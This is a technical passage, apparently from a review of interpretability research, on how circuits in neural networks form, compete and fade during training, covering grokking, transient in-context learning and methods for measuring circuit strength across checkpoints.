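*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) agrees that a fast lazy phase comes before a slower one, but states that grokking cannot occur in regression (predicting numbers) without weight decay. The disagreement may depend on what counts as fitting the data. If the network fits the data exactly, the loss has no gradient, but a small remaining error can still train the features slowly.

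Cross-entropy always leaves some error in exact arithmetic, but in the two-circuit example the general circuit grows far too slowly without weight decay. By $t \approx 260{,}000$, its logit has grown only from 0.001 to 0.01, while the memorising circuit's has risen from 5.3 to 16.6.

At about that point, rounding errors become another obstacle. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that these errors can stop learning completely. Let the *margin* $M$ be the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the combined level of all the others. Standard software calculates the probability of the correct answer as $1/(1 + e^{-M})$. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, $1 + e^{-M}$ rounds to exactly 1 when the margin passes about 16.6. The gradient on the correct answer's logit then becomes zero, even though the exact probability is still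 slightly below 1.

Prieto and colleagues found that generalisation stopped when these errors began, and that it stopped later with 64-bit numbers. Deliberately setting the same gradients to zero had a very similar effect. They then replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. With this change, networks without weight decay grokked on three standard tasks, even though their weight norms rose substantially.

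Grokking therefore does not require the norm to fall. But the result does not rule out efficiency as an explanation, because efficiency is the logit produced per unit of norm, which can rise while the logit and the norm both increase. Earlier proofs for certain networks show that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to increase the margin relative to the norm even without weight decay. This may be one of the other tendencies that Varma and colleagues had in mind.

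Prieto and colleagues focus more on what happens just after memorisation, when the gradient mostly scales up the existing weights. This makes the network more confident without changing its answers. When they removed this part of the gradient, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 updates, without overfitting first. In their view, weight decay helps mainly because it counteracts the scaling and keeps the logits small enough to avoid rounding errors.

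Their replacement function altered the loss itself, which might have helped in other ways. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, avoided this problem by calculating the usual loss more accurately:

| Task | Weight decay | Standard calculation | Accurate calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ modulo 31 | Yes | 94% test accuracy on average | 100%, reached sooner |
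| $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 | No | Rises to 61%, then drops to 23% | Rises to 85% |

The accurate version also removed sudden spikes in the training loss, which researchers call *slingshots*. Barron and colleagues trace them to the running average of squared gradients in Adam's denominator. Once rounding has kept the gradients near zero for a while, this average becomes tiny. When a few examples slip back below the threshold, their gradients return and Adam takes a very large step. In these experiments, at least, the spikes came from rounding, whereas Pope had interpreted similar spikes as moments when circuits merged. The networks learned the rule faster without the spikes.

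These numerical results explain why grokking often fails without weight decay, but they do not explain ungrokking, in which a network switches from a working general circuit back to memorisation. Repeating the ungrokking experiment with the accurate loss and no weight decay would help to test whether only weight decay makes a network drop the less efficient circuit. If so, the network should keep the general rule on the smaller dataset. If gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, the network should still move towards memorisation, though perhaps too slowly to observe.

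## When competing circuits share parts

In the grokking example, the memorising circuit and the general one had separate weights, so one could shrink while the other grew. But competing circuits can also share sub-circuits. Training then cannot completely remove one circuit without damaging the other, and whatever strengthens the shared part helps both.

The best-studied example involves *in-context learning* (ICL), in which a model uses examples in its input to do a task, with no change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that transformers can acquire this ability and then lose it while their training loss keeps falling. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a replacement, in which the model will "dismantle the ICL circuit" and install another.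 Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) looked inside the networks in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* and found that the second circuit reuses much of the first.

### Two ways to label a character

The experiments used small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads and no ordinary neurons. The training images showed handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, and each class kept the same label throughout training. Each training sequence contained two labelled images followed by a third, the query, whose label the network had to predict. One of the labelled images always belonged to the same class as the query.

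The network could therefore find the matching image in the context and copy its label, or it could store every class's label in its weights. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested checkpoints on sequences that never occurred in training. Suppose class X has always had label 24 and class Y label 25, and the query is an image of X:

| Test | Labelled images in the context | Answer from context | Answer from stored labels |
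|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequence | X is 24, Y is 25 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | X is 0, Y is 1 | 0 | None that fits |
| Flipped labels | X is 25, Y is 24 | 25 | 24 |
| Right label, wrong image | Y is 24, Z is 31 | No match | 24 |
| Label absent | Y is 25, Z is 31 | No match | 24 |

In all but the last test, the researchers compared only the scores of the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In-context learning appeared first, and the network followed the context when the labels were flipped. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies and gradually shifted from using the context to recalling stored labels. By the end, it always gave the stored label on flipped sequences.

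The network's final strategy was a hybrid of memorising and copying. The weights stored which label belonged to the query, but the network could produce that label only by copying it from the context. Singh and colleagues call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*. When the right label was absent from the context, accuracy was only 0.08% even after much longer training, compared with 0.008% for guessing.

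### Swapping layers between checkpoints

The in-context strategy used the induction circuit described earlier, with heads in layer 1 attending from each label to the image just before it.

In the hybrid strategy, layer 2 still attended from the query to a label and copied it, but the layer 1 heads now attended from each label to itself. The researchers believe these heads had learned to turn a label into a typical representation of its class, which the query could then match, but they could not verify this directly.

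To find out which layer caused the switch, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run:

- They gave every checkpoint the layer 2 and output weights from the end of training. Once the first circuits had formed, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. Even at the height of in-context learning, the network worked with a layer 2 from a time when the ability had vanished.
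- They took the input weights and layer 1 from one checkpoint and put them into all later ones. The later networks then behaved like the earlier checkpoint, and the switch stopped where it was.

Changes in layer 1 therefore account for the switch, while layer 2 does nearly the same job before and after. The swaps exchange half the network at a time, so they don't show what each head contributes.

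Whether training pruned the induction heads depends on whether we judge them by what they attend to or by their weights. On flipped sequences, the heads came to attend to the stored label instead of the one that the context supports. Training had removed the attention to the previous token in layer 1, but the heads would still have performed in-context learning with their existing weights if layer 1 had supplied the right input.

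The hybrid circuit also came to depend on layer 1, although a one-layer transformer can learn the same strategy. When the researchers cut layer 1's contribution to the keys in layer 2, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% on the test that places the right label beside the wrong image.

### Why the temporary strategy appears at all

Competition can explain why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears. Singh and colleagues argue that the slowly developing hybrid circuit helps in-context learning form. To test this, they reassigned the labels in every sequence in some runs, so that only in-context learning worked. In other runs, every sequence had the right label beside the wrong image, so that only the hybrid worked.

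| Training set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Only in-context learning works | Long plateau, very slow learning |
| The same, with a fixed layer 2 from the end of an ordinary run | In-context learning forms quickly |
| The same, with a fixed layer 2 from a hybrid-only run at 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | In-context learning forms |
| The same, with a fixed layer 2 from earlier or later in the hybrid-only run | In-context learning does not form |
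| Ordinary data, but layer 1 cannot attend to the previous token | No in-context learning; the hybrid develops almost as usual |

In-context learning was harder to acquire when it was the only strategy available. It needs several sub-circuits to work at once, and a ready-made layer 2 supplies one of them. The layer 2 from an ordinary run may have been useful because of the earlier period of in-context learning, so the researchers also took layers from a hybrid-only run. Those layers had never been part of an in-context circuit, but they could support one for a time, after which they had probably become too specialised.

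In the ordinary run, in-context learning had formed by about 3 million sequences, long before the hybrid-only run produced a usable layer 2. Perhaps layer 2 becomes usable sooner in the ordinary run because both strategies train it. The experiments show that a layer 2 built for the hybrid can support in-context learning, but they don't measure how much the hybrid helps in an ordinary run.

The help is also one-sided, since the hybrid hardly needed in-context learning to develop. When the researchers switched a hybrid-only network to ordinary data early on, in-context learning appeared for a while, but when they switched later, the nearly finished hybrid prevented it from appearing at all. They call this mixture of help and rivalry *strategy coopetition*, after a term for competitors who also cooperate.

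Another possible explanation is that the random starting weights happened to contain most of an in-context circuit. The researchers identified three layer 1 heads that the circuit relied on, disabled them and retrained the network from the same starting weights. In-context learning still formed, only slightly later, which counts against this explanation.

### A toy model with shared parts

Singh and colleagues reduced the interaction to four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which gradient descent adjusts towards target values marked with a star. Mechanism 1 stands for in-context learning and consists of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Mechanism 2 stands for the hybrid and consists of $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ represent layer 2, while $a$ and $d$ represent the two roles of layer 1. The loss is

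$$\left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right)\times\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

In words, this is (mechanism 1 loss + $\mu_1$) × mechanism 2 loss + a competition penalty. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a mechanism works only if all three of its vectors are right. Each part of the formula has a separate effect:

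- Multiplying the two losses means that either mechanism can lower the total, and that success by one reduces the gradient for the other.
- The constant $\mu_1$ is an error that remains even when mechanism 1 is perfect. Only mechanism 2 can bring the total loss to zero.
- The last term penalises the network for keeping both $a$ and $d$, because layer 1 cannot fully play both roles. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.
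- Both mechanisms train $b$ and $c$, so progress on either one can help the other.

In the simulations, $d$ had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20. The loss averages over entries, so each entry of $d$ gets a smaller gradient and mechanism 2 learns more slowly. Mechanism 1 therefore forms first.

A version with single numbers shows why it then vanishes. Let all the targets be 1, and suppose $b$ and $c$ have already reached them. The other two change at the rates

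$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2(1-a)(1-d)^2 - 2\alpha a d^2 \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = 2\left[(1-a)^2+\mu_1\right](1-d) - 2\alpha a^2 d$$

With $\mu_1 = \alpha = 0.1$, the values in the paper, and mechanism 1 complete at the start:

| Time $t$ | $a$ (mechanism 1) | $d$ (mechanism 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

At first, $d$ grows at a rate of 0.2, compared with 2.2 if mechanism 1 had not formed. This slowdown is gradient starvation, but it is only partial because of $\mu_1$. As $d$ approaches 1, the term that maintains $a$ disappears and the competition penalty shrinks $a$ towards zero. The total loss falls throughout, so no one could tell from the training loss that a mechanism was being lost.

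If $\mu_1$ were zero, $d$ would get no gradient at the start and mechanism 1 would last. If $\alpha$ were zero, mechanism 2 would still form, but $a$ would stay at 1 even though it was redundant.

In the full simulation, mechanism 2 also got slightly worse for a short time just as mechanism 1 was nearly complete, an effect the researchers had not built in. They went back to the transformer's loss on the hybrid test and found a similar bump. The match is encouraging, but the rise and fall themselves are weak evidence for the form of the loss, because the researchers chose that form to reproduce them.

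### A data change that made in-context learning last

The model's prediction about $\mu_1$ is a better test. If in-context learning could do the task as well as the hybrid, it should become permanently dominant because it forms faster. In the ordinary data, in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, whereas the hybrid matched the query to a label that never varied.

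Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 images, so storing the labels was no harder than before. In-context learning emerged and stayed, and the network kept following the context on flipped sequences. The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer with ordinary neurons. That comparison is less complete, because in-context learning fades much more slowly in the larger network and had not fully disappeared even without the change.

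### Competing algorithms for Markov chains

Transient in-context learning also occurs in a quite different task. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can count how often each state occurs, or how often each transition between states occurs. It can then predict directly from these counts, or use them to identify which training chain produced the sequence and apply that chain's memorised probabilities. These choices give four algorithms.

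Park and colleagues reproduced a network's predictions almost exactly as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, with weights that changed during training. With 64 training chains, the network first predicted from counts of single states and then from counts of transitions. Counting transitions also works on new chains. After about 1,000 steps, the network slowly shifted to recalling stored chains, which gives a lower loss on the training chains but fails on new ones. The averages fitted to training chains also predicted how performance on new chains rose and fell.

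Park and colleagues describe this as competition, but their weights measure each algorithm's share of the output and don't show whether the circuits overlap. Two separate circuits could produce the same weights as two that share most of their parts. Gibson, Cui and Reddy later traced the circuits in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). Both algorithms that use transitions rely on layer 1 heads that attend to the previous state. In layer 2, the generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state, while the memorising circuit averages over the whole sequence to identify the chain. Layer 1 keeps its role while layer 2 changes, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found.

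Gibson and colleagues also tested the competition by changing how fast the circuits formed. Their networks learned to generalise only when trained on more than about 94 chains. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled this threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised the threshold tenfold. These results support the idea of a race between circuits, but they don't show whether the shared layer 1 heads help the second circuit to form. Testing that would require swaps like those in the character task.

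Fading does not depend on induction heads either. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, observed it in three tasks, one of which requires only counting the colours of balls drawn from an urn. They predicted the networks' behaviour throughout training from a trade-off between each strategy's loss and its complexity, without using the weights. A better strategy that forms more slowly may therefore be enough to make an earlier one fade. Shared parts help explain why the temporary strategy forms so quickly in the character task, and why so much of its circuit remains after the strategy fades.

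### Limits for large language models

None of these experiments shows that large language models lose in-context learning if they train for longer. In the character task, the model could use a stored label instead of the context in every training sequence. But ordinary text constantly introduces names and facts that occur nowhere else, and a model has no stored answers for these.

The results also depend on details of the set-up. In the two-layer networks of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning emerged with only one of the three methods they tried for encoding word order. When they added ordinary neurons and used fewer images per class, it faded and then came back. Park and colleagues found that a network with vectors four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before the generalising algorithm appeared, presumably because the wider network memorised faster. They warn that it may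 be impossible to make claims about in-context learning that hold in every setting.

Small language models can lose a rule they have learned during ordinary training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". It chose correctly 94% of the time by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, although the kind of text it trained on had not changed. Web text's general tendency to favour "he" had overridden the rule. Among the public Pythia models, the smaller ones showed a similar rise and fall in accuracy, but models with 410 million weights or more did not.

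This loss may work differently from the one in the character task. As the rule collapsed, the name's gender became harder to read from the model's internal vectors, which suggests that part of the pathway had decayed. Li and Sreedhar found no single head that carried the preference in the collapsed models, whereas one head carried most of it in models that kept the rule. They describe their analysis of individual heads as exploratory, and it does not show whether the rule and the preference for "he" share a sub-circuit.

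## How to measure a circuit's strength during training

A test like Li and Sreedhar's can show that a network has lost a rule, but not which circuit changed. To find out, researchers measure circuits at successive checkpoints. They can look at a circuit's weights, its behaviour, its effect on the output or the shape of the loss around the current weights. They can reach different conclusions about whether a circuit is getting stronger, depending on which measure they use.

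### Weights

The simplest measure is the norm of a circuit's weights, but the earlier two-token example showed a pathway gaining influence while its norm shrank. The product of the weights along a pathway is a better guide. For a previous-token head that feeds an induction head, Elhage and colleagues used a ratio of this kind:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

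Here $W_{OV}$ determines what the first head copies, and $W_{QK}$ determines how the second head matches queries with keys. The ratio is close to zero if the second head hardly reads what the first one writes. The ratio stays the same if all the weights in either matrix double.

Weights show what a pathway can pass on, but not what it does pass on for real inputs. They also may not show whether a component helps or hinders. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how closely the input weights of various components matched the output of an important neuron in four language models. The match predicted how strongly each component responded to that neuron, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but not whether the component reinforced or opposed the neuron's effect.

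### Behavioural scores

A behavioural score measures how closely a component does what its supposed job requires. For induction heads, researchers use the *prefix-matching score*. They feed the model $T$ random tokens followed by the same $T$ tokens again, and average the attention that the head pays to the right place:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T} A_{i,\;i-T+1}$$

$A_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The token at position $i$ also occurred at $i-T$, so the head should attend to $i-T+1$, the position right after that earlier occurrence. A head that puts all its attention there scores 1. With $T = 50$, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

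The score takes little compute, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used it to track heads through the training of small Pythia models. But it measures only attention, which was an unreliable guide in the sparse addition and layer-swapping experiments.

Counting the heads above a threshold can also make a gradual change look sudden. If three heads' scores rise smoothly from 0.2 to 0.5 between two checkpoints and the threshold is 0.4, the number of induction heads jumps from zero to three. Plotting the scores themselves avoids this.

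### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation measures what depends on a component. If $m$ is the component's normal output on input $x$, $m'$ is the replacement and $Y$ is a measure of the behaviour, the effect is

$$S = Y(x, m') - Y(x, m)$$

A standard test prompt is "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", where the model should continue with "Mary". $Y$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If $Y$ falls from 3 to 1 when researchers replace a head's output, the effect of the replacement is −2.

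The measured effect depends on what replaces the component's output. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero, *mean ablation* with the component's average output, and *resample ablation* with its output on an unrelated text. *Activation patching* usually takes the output from a similar prompt with one important detail changed. For example, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes a prompt about a war that began in 1973, in which the model has to give a later year for the war's end. If the replacement comes from the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year, the component still carries the information that there was a war and a starting year, but not that the answer must be later than 73. Zero ablation removes all of this information and can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use.

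Researchers can also do the opposite and replace everything *except* the circuit. *Faithfulness* is then the share of the behaviour that survives:

$$\Phi = \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}$$

$Q$ is the change in $Y$ between the altered prompt and the original one. The ratio of the circuit's $Q$ to the full model's $Q$ is 1 when the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that this ratio can become very large when the model barely shows the behaviour. On one prompt, it differed from 1 by 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges (connections between components), but by about 80 for a larger circuit.

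This is especially likely at early checkpoints, because the behaviour has hardly begun to develop. If $Q$ is 0.01 for the model and 0.05 for the circuit, faithfulness is 5, although the two values differ by only 0.04. Their difference is safer for comparing checkpoints.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Patching every edge separately takes at least one run of the model per edge and prompt, and Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in a model with 13 billion weights. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

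$$S \approx (m' - m)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial m}$$

The estimate assumes that $Y$ changes linearly, so it can become very inaccurate as a circuit grows. Suppose a component adds $a$ to the logit margin between the right answer and the only alternative, and the margin would otherwise be zero. The probability of the right answer is then $1/(1+e^{-a})$ with the component and falls to 0.5 without it.

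| Component's contribution $a$ | Actual loss of probability | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The component becomes more important throughout training, but the estimate peaks and then falls almost to zero because the probability saturates. Someone who plotted the estimate would conclude that the circuit had faded. Measuring the margin instead of the probability solves the problem in this example, but networks also contain other functions that saturate.

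*Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two states. They give each point equal weight, even if the component's output changes mostly in one part of the path. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much the output changes there, a quantity called *conductance*. They prove that when several branches simply add up, conductance ranks them in the same order as patching does, whereas integrated gradients may not. The circuits their method found were also equally or more consistent across new samples of prompts.

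Whichever method is used to score the edges, researchers must still decide how many to keep. Bhaskar and colleagues describe one earlier method that removes edges one at a time if their effect is below a threshold, and another that keeps a fixed number with the highest scores. Neither handles redundancy well, because if either of two edges is enough for the task, removing one has no effect until the other is gone too. Bhaskar and colleagues instead train a mask over all the edges together. On the Mary and John task, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges to reach the same faithfulness.

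### Features matched across checkpoints

A head keeps its position throughout training, but a feature can move to different neurons, so a *crosscoder* is used to match features between checkpoints. It is a separate small network trained to rebuild the activations of several checkpoints from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

A feature's strength at a checkpoint can be read from the size of the weights that rebuild the activations from it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compare the feature's causal effect instead. If $IE_1$ and $IE_2$ are the estimated effects of ablating it at two checkpoints, their *relative indirect effect* is

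$$\frac{|IE_2|}{|IE_1| + |IE_2|}$$

A value near 0 means the feature matters mainly at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters mainly at the later one. For example, a feature that detects prepositions in Pythia-1B had nearly all its effect at the last of three checkpoints.

The ratio hides the size of the effect. Growth from 0.001 to 0.01 and growth from 0.1 to 1 both give 0.91. The ratio also discards the sign, so a feature that switches from helping to harming can score 0.5. It therefore helps to report the underlying effects next to the ratio. Activations from very early checkpoints may be hard to describe with a few active features, although Bayazit and colleagues report that their crosscoders reconstructed them fairly well. Those crosscoders cover one middle layer, so they track features but not the connections that make up a circuit.

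### The local learning coefficient

All these measures require researchers to choose a component, feature or behaviour to look at. For the addition circuit's restricted and excluded losses, they must also know which frequencies the finished circuit uses. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) requires neither. It measures how many ways there are to change the weights near a solution without raising the loss.

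Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, for small $\epsilon$ this volume shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the LLC. If the loss is $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$, both weights have to be right. The low-loss region is a small disc, and making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes its area 100 times smaller, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(1-ab)^2$, only the product has to be right. The region is a thin band around a curve of solutions, its area shrinks only tenfold, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The second solution is more *degenerate*, meaning that the weights have more freedom.

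Nobody can calculate these volumes for a transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead let a sampler wander near the current weights $w^*$ and recorded the average rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\,\overline{\ell_n(w)} - \ell_n(w^*)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\ell_n$ is the loss on them, the bar marks the average over the sampled weights, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss. Another setting keeps the sampler close to $w^*$. The researchers divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve flattened. In a small two-layer language model, they found five stages, two of which coincided with the formation of the induction circuit.

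The LLC describes the whole network, so researchers still needed attention scores to find out what had formed. It is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout training and report stable results if the sampler stays close enough to the starting point. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) found similar values at the end of ten training runs of a transformer with 3.3 million weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adapts the measure to individual attention heads and particular kinds of data. Since the estimates depend on the sampler, its settings should stay the same across checkpoints.

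### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if later components make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

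Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this *self-repair* for individual heads. They first calculated each head's *direct effect*, which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and the logit sometimes rose after ablation.

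Part of the effect needs no backup component. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector and lowers the divisor to $S'$, which scales up everything that is left. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

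If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and stop doing so when that output disappears.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such cancelling is the main explanation. They think most compensating components are *counterweights*, which always oppose another component in proportion to its signal. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts a quarter of that, so the pair contributes 1.5. Removing the neuron also removes the opposition, so the margin falls by 1.5 instead of 2, and something seems to have repaired a quarter of the damage.

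To test this, they changed the signal in small steps instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight should respond along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ is the remaining signal, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). $E$ is the component's contribution to the correct answer, and "own" is the part of it that does not depend on the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component is a counterweight. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at intermediate doses not used to fit them.

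The finding is strong for this task but may not apply to all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues picked components whose weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and a different selection could contain fewer counterweights. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, well below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for heads on ordinary text.

### When norm and causal effect disagree

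The table below uses invented numbers for two networks, A and B. The measurements in the first four columns are the same for both. The random components match the circuit in size.

| Updates | Circuit's weight norm | Fall in margin, circuit ablated | Fall in margin, random components ablated | Direct effect in A | Direct effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
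| 4,000 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 16,000 | 8.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 64,000 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Measuring only the norm suggests that the circuit strengthens throughout training, while measuring only the effect of ablation suggests that it forms by 4,000 updates and then fades until it matters little more than random components.

In network B, the circuit has lost influence, because its direct effect falls along with its causal effect. This is consistent with training pruning the circuit. The norm could still rise if, for example, attention had moved to other tokens while the weights that process the original tokens kept growing because they serve another function.

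In network A, the circuit still writes as much to the output as before, but other components now make up for 2.1 of the 2.5 when it is removed. They could be backups that are idle while the circuit works. In that case, training has made the circuit replaceable without weakening it. They could also be counterweights that always cancel most of its output, which would mean its net influence has fallen. Weakening the circuit in steps would help distinguish the two, and so would ablating it together with the suspected backups. If they are backups, the joint ablation should do much more damage than the separate ones added together.

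The direct effect is informative about a circuit's strength only if the circuit writes straight to the output. It can be close to zero for a previous-token head even when the model depends on that head.

### Circuits that change with the prompts and settings

A search can return different circuits from the same network. The usual measure of their overlap is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

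In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. Across three models and three tasks, the average index was only 0.56. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, and gradient estimates were even noisier.

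The search settings also affect which circuit is found. For the greater-than task in a model with about a billion weights, one search found a circuit of 28 edges. Changing how the search combined scores and replaced activations gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the first circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of the inputs.

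Wu and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt can also determine the circuit. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and the two groups' circuits had almost no overlap. In one case, patching the same circuit favoured plural verbs on one prompt and singular verbs on another. Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high index of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts, but this was an average over many prompts, and they did not paraphrase the verb task. A circuit found from mixed templates may therefore be an average of several circuits that form at different times in training.

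### Do published circuits pass statistical tests?

Shi and colleagues asked whether six published circuits meet the criteria that researchers set for them. Two came from transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. The other four came from trained models and handled induction, the Mary and John task, the greater-than task and variable names in Python documentation. The researchers used three strict tests:

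- *Equivalence.* The circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model, so each should outscore the other on about half of the examples.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers had added at random.

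| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The researchers could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. But both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the network.

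Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes whenever the test doesn't detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real difference. At an early checkpoint, a circuit could pass the equivalence test because neither it nor the model can do the task yet.

The later work by Méloux and by Wu casts doubt on an assumption behind these tests, that each task has only one circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit varies, and tentatively suggest calling it stable if its average index over at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. Wu and colleagues think it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Following a circuit through training can still be useful if researchers state the prompts and settings they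 used to find it.

### A protocol for tracking a circuit

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. *Choose the behaviour and the measure before looking at the checkpoints.* Use several prompt templates and report each one separately. Prefer a margin between logits to accuracy or probability, which can saturate, and keep the same type of ablation throughout.
2. *Save more checkpoints early on.* Many circuits form in a small part of training. Saving at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 takes only 11 checkpoints. Add more wherever the behaviour or the LLC changes quickly.
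3. *Search for the circuit afresh at each checkpoint.* Repeat the search on resampled prompts to see how much it varies. If the index is 0.56 between resamples at one checkpoint, an index of 0.56 between two checkpoints is no evidence that the circuit has changed.
4. *Follow the final circuit backwards as well.* This avoids variation in the search, but on its own it would miss a circuit that did the same job earlier and then disappeared, such as the memorising circuit in grokking.
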